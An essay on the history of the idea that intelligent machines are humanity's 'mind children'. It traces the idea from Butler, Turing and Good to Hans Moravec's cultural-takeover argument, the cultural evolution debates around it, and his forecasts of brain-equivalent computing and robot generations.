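# Intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children": the history of an idea from Moravec to the AI successionists

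## Machines as offspring before 1988

"Mind children" means intelligent machines regarded as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it the title of a book in 1988, and since the late 1970s a number of roboticists, AI researchers and technology founders have written about machines in similar terms. Many of them expect succession, meaning that AI will take humans' leading place on Earth, or in the future generally, and some welcome it. The view that succession would be good, or that people should at least not resist it, is called successionism.

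The same machine can be described as a tool that serves its user, a rival whose gains are people's losses, a copy of one particular person's mind, or a descendant that comes from humans, carries on something of theirs and may well outlive them. "Mind children" is a description of the last kind, and it suggests a parent's attitude. Parents generally expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better, so a future that looks like defeat to someone who thinks of machines as rivals can look normal to someone who thinks of them as children.

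### Inheritance and succession

The claim that machines could be humanity's descendants depends on cultural inheritance, because a robot has no DNA but people can teach it. Genetic inheritance passes DNA from parents to offspring and changes slowly, by mutation and selection over many generations. Cultural inheritance passes on knowledge, skills and values through teaching, records and artefacts. People can inherit culture from strangers or the long dead, and they can pass on something they learned last week.

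How far culture follows evolutionary rules of its own is an open question. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), argued that cultural evolution is already overtaking biological evolution, since the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. One theory he reviewed, the "dual inheritance" theory of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, uses the mathematics of population genetics to model how culture changes. Boyd and Richerson accept that their models cannot yet make quantitative predictions, and Dick conceded that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted. Anyone who presents thinking machines as the next stage of cultural evolution is extrapolating from a trend, as Dick admitted he was doing.

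A successor is whatever comes next. Mammals succeeded the dinosaurs as the dominant large land animals without descending from them. A descendant comes from its ancestors and inherits something from them, but it need not replace them, since children can live alongside their parents for decades. A machine that wiped out its makers and kept nothing of theirs would be their successor but hardly their descendant.

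Two more terms recur in this literature. Superintelligence means machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer. Unlike a mind child, an upload would continue or duplicate somebody who already existed.

### Evolving machines from Butler to the pulp magazines

The idea that machines might take over from people is much older than the computer. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) surveyed early writing, mostly in English, about machines that reproduce and evolve. They found that such writing began in the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The most common theme was the fear that machines would displace humans as the dominant intelligent species, and most of the writers thought the rise of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable.

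The best-known of these texts is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler, later a novelist, was then a sheep farmer. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*. He argued that usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection does for animals, so the watch might one day drive the clock to extinction. People were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would serve them as intellect serves humans. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would become the machines' domestic animals and live rather well, because the machines would need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. But he then called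 for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Butler's letter describes the machines as rivals and never calls them humanity's children. He expected them to be better than people, free of jealousy and avarice, and thought people would come to look up to them. He used many family terms, but he applied them to the machines' own families. Humans assist at the birth of the machines' young, machines become the parents of machines, and their ancestor is the lever.

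Butler did not keep to one view of machines. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book on self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin trace his views through the next decade and note that commentators still disagree about whether the 1863 letter was meant to support Darwin or to criticise him. In a second letter to *The Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), Butler described machines as extra limbs of the human body and wrote that "we are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", which makes humans the offspring of machines rather than their parents. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines are something like parasites that prey on people's preference for material over spiritual interests.

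Other Victorians took up the theme. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge discussion club an imaginary machine that learned by tightening the bands between its wheels. He suggested that it might make others like itself, and he called these its descendants, again meaning the machine's rather than humanity's. In an 1879 essay, George Eliot imagined humans growing feeble and dying out, succeeded by machines that repair and reproduce themselves without consciousness and inherit nothing she valued.

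The clearest forerunner of "mind children" in Taylor and Dorin's survey is John W. Campbell's pulp magazine story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which humans and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a more intelligent machine to fight them, which leads to a still more intelligent one, and the last in the series drives the invaders off, but too late to save the humans. One of the last two people alive finds comfort in the thought that "the children of men still live", and that the machines will go on in better bodies, without sickness or decay. The story treats the machines as humanity's offspring in the full sense, and this consolation is easier to accept because the invaders, rather than the machines, killed the humans.

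Taylor and Dorin group Butler, Eliot and Campbell with the playwright Karel Čapek and the novelist S. Fowler Wright under the idea that humans are creating their own successors. The idea fits all five, but of the passages Taylor and Dorin quote, only Campbell's refers to the children of men.

### Turing, McLuhan and Good

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the idea of a childlike machine to computer science. In it, the British mathematician proposed a test of whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that a program able to pass would need about a thousand million binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. Turing wanted a quicter method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of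 its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He therefore suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which he thought should be far simpler, and then educating it.

Turing expected to need several attempts at this "child machine", and he compared the process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. In this scheme, each trial machine inherits from earlier ones, and the human acts as breeder and teacher. Turing thought that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. A machine taught this way would inherit culture from its human teachers, but Turing did not draw that conclusion. He saw the child machine as an easier route to an adult program. He reported teaching one such machine a few things, but by methods too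 unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

His remark about procreation comes elsewhere in the paper, in his answer to the objection that only humans have souls and only souls can think. Accepting these premises for the sake of argument, Turing replied that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than people do in "the procreation of children". In either case they would provide a dwelling for a soul that God had made. The comparison addresses whether building such machines is impious and leaves open what they would be to their makers. Turing then dismissed the exchange as mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not much impress him. Near the end of the paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which presents them as friendly rivals.

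The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used a sexual image instead of a parental one. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he argued that every technology extends some part of the human body, and that people who use these extensions end up serving them, as a cowboy serves his horse. He wrote that man thus becomes "the sex organs of the machine world", as the bee is of the plant world, and enables it to evolve new forms. In return, man gains wealth. McLuhan repeated the comparison later in the book, adding that men have always played this part.

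McLuhan's comparison casts people as the pollinators of machines rather than their parents. Butler had used the same comparison with bees in *Erewhon*. McLuhan said nothing in the passage about machines outliving or replacing people. He was concerned with what technology does to its users, whom he thought numb to its effects.

A year later, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made an argument that much later writing about succession relies on. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent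 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but warned that the value could be positive or negative, since the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

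Good expected people to instruct the first ultraintelligent machine much as they instruct a child, and he thought that such machines might be feared, respected and "perhaps even loved". But his subject was how machines would improve. After the first machine, earlier machines would design later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would follow. His argument would hold even if nothing human survived this redesign. It therefore supports a forecast that humanity will have successors, but a writer who wants to call them heirs must also explain why machines that rebuild themselves would keep what people gave them.

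### Jastrow's silicon species

Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, came closest to the later idea, though his account varied between texts. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for *Time* in the late 1970s, he observed that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946 while human intelligence had hardly changed. He expected silicon to start matching the brain in the 1990s.

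The essay calls the computer "child of man's brain rather than his loins" in a passage setting out the opinion of John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who foresaw a lasting partnership. Humans would supply computers with electricity, spare parts and the means of reproduction, and computers would look after society in return, supporting their parents rather than replacing them. Jastrow himself thought the partnership would not last very long. He predicted that a new species, probably made of silicon, would "arise out of man" and surpass him as he had surpassed *Homo erectus*. Judging by the history of life, he expected the new species to take about a million years to evolve, which is odd given his date for machines that match the brain.

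Elsewhere Jastrow described a weaker kinship between humans and machines. In a 1978 interview with *Penthouse*, reprinted in part by the blog Afflictor, he said that computers would triumph as the mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs, which makes them humanity's successors but not its descendants. His book *The Enchanted Loom*, from the early 1980s, has a chapter titled "Our Brain's Successor", but it also predicts that a newer brain will join the human cortex and work with it, just as the cortex grew over the older reptilian brain. In a passage quoted in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Jastrow imagined a bold scientist who transfers the contents of his mind into a computer and lives on there, but this is mind uploading, which concerns the survival of a particular person rather than the creation of offspring.

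Jastrow left it unclear what his silicon species would inherit from humans. He told *Penthouse* that they would have no human emotions and might have a sense of beauty beyond our imagining, but not a human one. They would be humanity's offspring mainly because humans had made them. Moravec, whose first essay on the subject dates from 1978, said more definitely that they would inherit human culture.

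## Moravec's argument that machines inherit human culture

Hans Moravec, born in 1948, became interested in robots in Austria at the age of four, when he and his father made a wooden man that moved at the turn of a crank, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview he gave that year. The family moved to Canada, where he won first prize at a Montreal high-school science fair with a light-seeking robotic turtle, as Dike Blair mentions in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. In a 1995 profile for *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Charles Platt described another high-school student telling Moravec that no machine could ever be truly human.

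As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec took over the Stanford Cart, a metal plate on bicycle wheels with a camera on top, and tried to make it cross a room on its own. The cart stood still for ten to fifteen minutes while a computer processed the camera's pictures, then rolled forward about a metre and stopped to take more. At that rate, crossing a twenty-metre room would take three to five hours.

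In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec recalled that each glimpse through the robot's eye was a mosaic of a million points. The computer needed seconds just to go through every point, minutes to find a few patterns and hours to fully match the views from two eyes, whereas human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought existing computers needed only the right programs. Moravec thought they also needed to be about a million times more powerful, and he later based a timetable on that estimate. He began to argue his case in public, and in 1978 the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version of it.

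### The 1978 essay

Another essay with a 1978 copyright, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, is the earliest to state Moravec's idea clearly. He based his confidence in thinking machines partly on the history of animals. The ancestors of humans and octopuses diverged about a billion years ago, before either had a brain, yet both lines produced intelligent animals. Crows, whales and elephants also evolved intelligence on separate branches. Moravec inferred that intelligence develops naturally and needs no improbable leaps. This is some evidence that evolution can produce intelligence repeatedly, but it does not show that engineers can build it.

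He then wrote that machines develop through intelligence, language, culture, science and technology, which is much faster than human evolution through DNA, the nucleated cell, sex and personal death. He estimated that the ancestors of humans went 100 million years between significant changes, and that machines were making similar advances in decades. He expected machines to overtake people and spread into space, and concluded that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

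In that sentence, Moravec counted machines as progeny even though they would get only the equivalent of an upbringing from humans. Human children usually get both their genes and much of their upbringing from their parents.

Moravec had just told readers that intelligent machines would threaten their existence, and he knew this might alarm them. He reassured them that the machine civilisation would "certainly take along everything we consider important", including the information in human minds and genes. Living people, even a whole human community, could then be reconstituted if the occasion arose. He wrote that people are bound to die anyway and are immortal only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as robust as possible. He then described a way of moving a human mind into a computer, for readers who would rather not be surpassed by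 their creations.

This consolation is weaker than it sounds, because Moravec gave no reason for the word "certainly" and because keeping a record of people is different from keeping the people themselves. If humans survived only as stored information, the machines would decide whether it was ever appropriate to bring them back.

### Genetic takeover, from clay to nucleic acids

Moravec later found a biological precedent in an unusual theory of how life began, proposed in the 1960s by the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith thought nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genes today, were too elaborate to have arisen by chance. He proposed that the earliest genes were instead flaws in clay crystals.

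A clay crystal grows out of a solution and breaks into pieces, which then grow themselves. If the pattern of flaws in the crystal repeats as it grows, the pieces inherit that pattern. Some patterns may also help the clay last. In a porous rock, for example, water would wash away crystals that were too loose, while crystals that were too dense would block the solution they needed to grow. Natural selection could therefore act on clay in principle.

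In Cairns-Smith's account, some organic molecules stick to the clay's surface and help it to grow or protect it, so the clays that produce such molecules do well. Eventually one kind of molecule, a forerunner of today's genes, begins to replicate too, and for a while the organism contains two hereditary materials. The newer one stores information more efficiently and gradually takes over the clay's functions, until the organism can do without the clay. Cairns-Smith called this replacement of one carrier of inherited information by another a genetic takeover. He compared it to building a stone arch on a scaffold, which the builders remove once the arch can stand.

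Few biologists accept the part about clay. Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, collected several verdicts on his web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith*. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry objected that nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay, and that even if clay could evolve, it might never have become complex enough to produce RNA. The physicist Paul Davies also saw very little experimental support for the theory, but thought "the basic principle of genetic takeover is sound". *The Origin of Life*, another page on the site, claims that takeovers very probably happened early in life's history, whether or not clay was involved.

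Moravec's argument depends only on the principle of takeover, with DNA in place of the clay and culture in place of the organic newcomer that first assists the clay and then takes over. Richard Dawkins had made the same comparison in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), writing that a new takeover, with computers in the lead, might leave "its parent DNA (and its grandparent clay…)" far behind.

The precedent helps explain how a descendant could have none of its ancestor's genes. If Cairns-Smith was right, living things today descend from clay organisms but have none of their genes, and the intermediate forms had both clay and nucleic acids. Humans, who have both genes and culture, would be the intermediate form between animals that live almost entirely by their genes and machines that live entirely by culture.

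But the precedent also counts against the consolation Moravec offered in 1978. Dawkins had pointed out in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that if DNA displaced some earlier replicator, no trace of that replicator remains in living things. In the theory of genetic takeover, nucleic acids replaced clay without copying the information it held. By analogy, the information in human genes would be lost too. Tyler, who expects a takeover by machines, wrote in 2014 that such events tend to bring mass extinctions and the loss of useful inherited information, on the blog that also carries *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015). Moravec could have answered that intelligent machines would be able to read and store a genome, which no early molecule could do with the information in clay, but the theory gives no reason to think that they would.

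### The argument in *Mind Children*

In September 1987 Moravec took the idea to a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with a paper called *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1987). Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* (1988) in October of the following year, and the takeover appears in its opening pages. Moravec's argument there has four steps:

1. Humans have two inheritances, their genes and their culture.
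2. Culture changes much faster than genes do, and people keep more and more of it outside their own bodies.
3. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need human biology.
4. Whatever carries human culture on is humanity's descendant.

Moravec wrote that humans evolved from organisms defined almost totally by their genes, but now also depend on a vast and growing body of information stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. What people have memorised is lost when they die, but the contents of a library can outlast everyone who wrote them.

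He wrote that culture had sped up in the last thousand years, especially with movable type, which made information flow faster. A decade later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1* (1998), he illustrated the gap between biological and cultural change with two pairs of pictures, one showing a village and a stone axe and the other showing Manhattan and a microprocessor. Humans evolved over more than a million years to suit the first pair, he wrote, but culture produced the second too quickly for human biology to keep up.

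In the third step of the argument, machines take over culture from humans. Moravec admitted in 1988 that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but he observed that machines were doing more each year to maintain it and help it grow. An intelligent robot, unlike a library, could read books and write new ones, and it could also build other robots. Once machines could do all this without human help, human DNA would be "out of a job", because culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next.

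Moravec made the last step through his choice of words rather than a separate argument. He described the machines of his day as newborns that needed parental care and would mature within a century into entities as complex as people. He predicted that they would eventually seek their own fortunes, as natural children do, while their aged parents faded away. Yet he also wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Unlike an heir, a usurper takes something while its owner still has a claim to it. Moravec used both ideas and did not seem to find them hard to reconcile.

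Some early readers missed Moravec's prediction that machines would replace people. Kirkus Reviews (1988) reported that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis, with robot proxies for working at a distance, computer glasses that show their wearers where they are, and robotic copies of human minds. In all of these, people use machines or become them. The reviewer treated these as Moravec's whole forecast and left out the future in which culture carries on without people.

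### Whether culture can break free of genes

That humans inherit both genes and culture is common ground. The dispute among students of evolution is over how far culture can go its own way. In 1981 Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote that natural selection acts on genes so as to "keep culture on a leash". A more recent paper, *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, defends their conclusion with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

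w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of offspring they have, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The last term measures any change in the trait between parent and offspring. The formula works for ideas as well as genes, because w can be the number of people who copy an individual instead of the number of children the individual has. An idea's cultural fitness can therefore differ from the genetic fitness of the people who hold it.

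The paper considers what happens when cultural and genetic fitness conflict. If a charismatic sect persuades many people to have no children, its teaching spreads, so its cultural fitness is high, but its converts leave no descendants. People whose genes make them a little harder to persuade will have more children on average, so over many generations people will become more careful about whom they copy. The paper concludes that genetic selection changes the rules by which people learn, "making minds more discriminating", and that cultural evolution therefore "cannot become completely autonomous".

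This conclusion depends on learners whose learning rules are in their genes, so it does not refute Moravec's claim that culture will one day do without human biology. A robot that learns from people, and later from other robots, has no such genes for selection to act on. Moravec accepted that culture would need people for as long as they had to maintain it. Selection also takes many human generations to make people more discriminating, and Moravec expected intelligent machines within a few.

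Tyler attacked the paper in a 2014 post on the same blog. He pointed out that natural selection always works against a species' extinction, yet dodos died out. The paper's reasoning would also seem to prove that a parasite can never wipe out its host, but avian malaria and bird pox very probably drove many of Hawaii's birds to extinction in the late nineteenth century. These cases show that an outcome can occur despite selection against it, but not that culture is likely to escape. Tyler added that a parasite is more dangerous when it does not depend on any one host, and he thought humans should start to worry when ideas can reproduce through networked machines without them, a condition that Moravec's argument also relies on.

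Tyler's blog also records that in 2012 Wilson still discounted the belief that robotic intelligence might overtake and replace human intelligence. It adds that Peter Richerson, a founder of dual inheritance theory, had once agreed that culture was on a leash, even if the dog on the end was big and clever. Richerson later wrote that if culture drives genetic evolution, it is by no means clear that genes control the process in the one-sided way Lumsden and Wilson had proposed.

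Two researchers at the University of Maine, the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood, go further. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, propose that the main channel of human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture. They compare the speed of the two with a version of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

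ΔZ = h²S / G

ΔZ is the change in the trait over a given time. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inheritance. S measures how strongly selection favours some values of the trait over others, and G is the generation time. For genes, G is the age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. Suppose a skill and a genetic trait are equally heritable and under equally strong selection. If people have children at twenty but pass on the skill a week after learning it, the skill will change about a thousand times as fast as the genetic trait.

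The other two quantities are less clear-cut. People make more errors in copying a skill than cells do in copying DNA, but teachers can correct their pupils. A pupil may learn from many people, which weakens selection, but can also choose to imitate only the best. Waring and Wood argue that culture can exceed genetic inheritance in both quantities, though they acknowledge that cultural heritability varies considerably between domains. Most of culture's advantage in speed comes from its short generations.

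Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?*, a report on the published version of their work, gives eyeglasses, surgery and fertility treatment as examples of culture solving a problem before genes can. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood said. But fertility treatment is meant to help people pass on their genes, so this is still far from a takeover.

Waring and Wood suggest measuring the shift as culture's share of the variation between people that culture and genes together explain. If that share were close to one, genes would hardly matter to how people differ, but people would still need them to live. Identical twins, for example, need their DNA even though genes explain none of the differences between them.

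Their work therefore supports Moravec's claim that culture outpaces genes, though it is a theory with proposed tests rather than a finished measurement. It offers little support for his claim that culture will leave biology behind. Waring and Wood do treat the replacement of RNA by DNA as the best-studied case of one carrier of inheritance giving way to another, which is close to Cairns-Smith's idea. But they describe a future of tightly knit human groups that adapt through culture. They also stress that each learner has to rebuild culture by watching and imitating others, rather than copying it the way DNA is copied. A book passes nothing on until someone reads it. Culture could leave human biology only if machines learned it as well as stored it. Whether machines could also run the mines, power stations and factories they would need is an engineering question outside the scope of both equations.

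### From carrying culture to being a descendant

If machines did all of this, their culture would descend from human culture as Italian descends from Latin, but it does not follow that the machines themselves would descend from humans. Roman schoolboys learned Greek literature, and historians may call Rome an heir of Greece, but the Romans were not the Greeks' children. To conclude that the machines would be humanity's descendants, Moravec had to assume that what matters about humanity is its culture.

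Moravec came close to defending this assumption in a passage of *Mind Children* about death. He described mind and body as partners in an "uneasy truce" that breaks down at the end of life. Genes usually survive in a person's children and other relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us." For someone who sees death this way, ordinary children preserve the less important half of a person, and a machine that preserved the other half would deserve to be called offspring at least as much. A parent who values a child for its own sake has no reason to agree. The speed of cultural evolution can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to value in a family.

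Even if culture is what matters, someone has to decide how much of it must survive. This is a difficulty for Moravec because a culture that changes quickly also drifts quickly from where it began. He predicted that a world of self-improving machines would differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry that preceded it, and nobody regards people as cultural heirs of that chemistry. If the machines changed that much, the first generation might be recognisably human in its knowledge and habits, while a much later one might have kept almost nothing. He could still call the later machines descendants, since descendants often differ greatly from their ancestors, but that would not mean anything people care about had survived.

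Moravec's account of how machines would inherit culture has also needed revision. In the 1980s he expected programmers to write robots' minds in separate modules and decide every detail of their motives. ChatGPT and similar systems are neural networks, which develop their abilities from large amounts of data with little human guidance. In the 2026 interview that Huxiu retells, Moravec said he had not expected such networks to succeed and admitted that they do not allow the control he had imagined. Because these systems learn from what people have written, they inherit culture more literally than the robots he described, but people have much less control over what they take from it.

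Moravec still used the comparison with families in the 1995 profile for *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University. When Platt asked about the demise of humanity, Moravec denied that it would be a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But human children continue the species, which would end if only machines remained, even if its culture continued.

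In the 2026 interview he also recalled a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had become a critic of AI. Weizenbaum told the audience that the future Moravec described amounted to the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. Both men were talking about a future in which machines carry on and people do not. Evidence about evolution could affect how likely that future seemed, but it could not settle whether the machines should be called humanity's killers or its children.

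## Moravec's timetable for robot minds and the human retirement

Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, and from the 1970s onwards he published the calculations behind his predicted dates. He estimated how much computing a brain does and how fast computers were getting cheaper, then used both to predict the year when an affordable computer would be as powerful as a brain. He assumed that suitable programs would follow once researchers had machines that could run them.

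### Measuring a brain

In his 1978 essay, Moravec measured a device's computing power by how many different things it might do next:

Compute power = log₂ N / t

Here N is the number of states the device could enter next, assuming all are equally likely, and t is the time it takes to change state. The result is in bits per second. A rock scores zero because its next state is completely predictable.

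Moravec applied the formula to the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used at the time. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands, one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast storage for arithmetic) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, so N was 2²⁷ and its base-2 logarithm was 27. At a million instructions a second, that gave 27 million bits a second. Some sequences of instructions have the same result, which lowers the figure, and data arriving from storage raises it, so he settled on about 10⁷ bits a second.

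For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state 1,000 times a second. If a neuron has two states, the whole brain has 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, which gives:

40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁻³ seconds = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

That is four million times the figure for the PDP-10, though Moravec called it about a million. He thought a separate calculation based on eyesight confirmed it, but he made an arithmetic error. He assumed the visual cortex did the work of 10,000 retinal operations a second, and converted this to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. The corrected calculation makes the brain about 12 million times as powerful as the computer, which is still within a factor of about three of the first result.

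A bigger problem is that the formula measures unpredictability rather than useful work, so a box of 40 billion switches flipping at random would score as high as a brain.

Moravec used the price of computing to turn this ratio into a date. Ten million dollars then bought about 100 times the speed of a PDP-10, so matching a brain would have taken 10,000 such machines. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, or 10,000-fold every twenty, so a single ten-million-dollar machine should be able to match a brain by about 2000. He also compared technology with evolution, which had taken about 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, to simple vertebrates, to humans. Technology had taken about thirty years to get from electronic switches to computers, and another thirty to reach semi-intelligent machines around 1980. One more step of that length would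 bring truly smart machines by 2010.

Moravec later dropped the formula and compared a piece of nerve tissue with a program that does the same job. He chose the retina, because biologists understood its circuits well and because robot vision programs also detect edges and movement. The retina reports on about a million small regions of an image ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each report:

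10⁶ regions × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he scaled this up 10,000 times to cover the whole brain and got 10¹³ calculations a second, the work of 10,000 Cray 2 supercomputers. His 1978 total was a similar number, but it counted bits rather than calculations. The two estimates are easier to compare in Moravec's usual unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A PDP-10 ran at 1 MIPS, so his 1978 estimate for the brain was about a million MIPS. His 1991 estimate was ten million, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) raised it to 100 million because he now took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina.

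The 1998 paper also mentions supercomputers that cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec's 1978 forecast of computer prices had therefore come true more or less on time, but his estimate of the brain's computing power had grown a hundredfold since then. This affected his timetable only modestly, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, and by the late 1990s computers seemed to be doubling in performance every year.

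All the later figures depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as the retina. The 1998 estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand or so neurons do together. He supported the estimate with the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could effectively apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

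Moravec also had to explain why AI had improved so slowly while computers improved so fast. He argued that typical AI workstations in 1990 were no faster than the 1-MIPS supercomputers AI pioneers had used in 1960, because the gains had gone into making computers cheaper and more numerous. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. But Hanson, an economist, also questioned whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer.

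### Four generations of robots

Moravec gave his fullest schedule in a May 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. The schedule starts with the "universal robot", a mass-produced machine that would run different programs for different physical jobs, as a personal computer does for office work. He expected four generations, each lasting about a decade.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Scale | New ability |
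|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary places |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | Primate | Simulating the world and itself |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million | Human | Reasoning |

Each generation has about thirty times the power of the last because Moravec expected computers to go on improving a thousandfold every twenty years.

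A first-generation robot would have a reptile's brainpower and "the personality of a washing machine". It could map its surroundings, find objects and control an arm, but it could not learn a new skill. In an example from the 1991 paper, if the robot banged its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen, the owner would have to move it or ask the manufacturer for a new program. A second-generation robot would have several ways of doing each step. Separate programs, which Moravec called conditioning modules, would mark a collision as bad and a quick job as good, and after enough collisions the robot would switch to its other hand.

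The third generation would do this learning in simulation, rehearsing the recipe many times in a virtual kitchen before touching the food. It could also copy a task after watching somebody else do it. In the fourth generation, engineers would connect the simulator to a reasoning program. A robot told that the bath was running would work out that it was going to overflow, and would turn off the tap. It could also accept very general orders, such as "make a smarter robot", and from then on robots would design their own successors.

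Moravec put perception and movement first because they had proved harder to give machines than reasoning. By the 1960s computers could prove theorems and play good checkers, but when researchers attached cameras and arms to them, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed. AI researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, so their brains have become extremely good at both. Abstract thinking is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, though nobody noticed this until they could compare people with computers. He concluded that robotics, which was adding animal abilities to machines a few at a time, was the quickest route to full intelligence.

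### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec changed his dates several times. He told Charles Platt, in the 1995 *Wired* profile *Superhumanism*, that in the 1970s he had expected machines to equal humans by the mid-1980s. In a note posted with his talk *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he hoped his work would lead to practical cleaning robots within the decade. In *Rise of the Robots* (December 1999), he still expected the first generation, lizard-like robots, by 2010 and the fourth, human-level robots, by 2040. But in *Robots, After All* (2003), he put the first generation at perhaps 2020 and the fourth possibly fifty years away. His estimates of the computing power each generation would need had also risen about tenfold since 1994.

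His forecast of computer prices has held up best. In 1998 he expected 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to cost about $1,000 at some point in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, that performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, close to $1,000 in 1998 money. The match is loose, because a graphics card reaches that speed only by performing the same operation on many numbers at once. Memory has lagged far behind. Moravec thought a brain's worth of computing needed 100 million megabytes, and the card has about 32,000.

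Robots have fallen well behind the 1994 schedule, which had trainable household machines in use before 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, and Seegrid, a company Moravec co-founded in 2003, makes vehicles that navigate factories and warehouses on their own. But these are specialised machines. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have staff guide it remotely through chores it could not yet do alone.

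Meanwhile, AI systems without bodies learned to converse. By 2026 they could also write large programs with little help and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but robots still struggled to fold laundry in an unfamiliar house.

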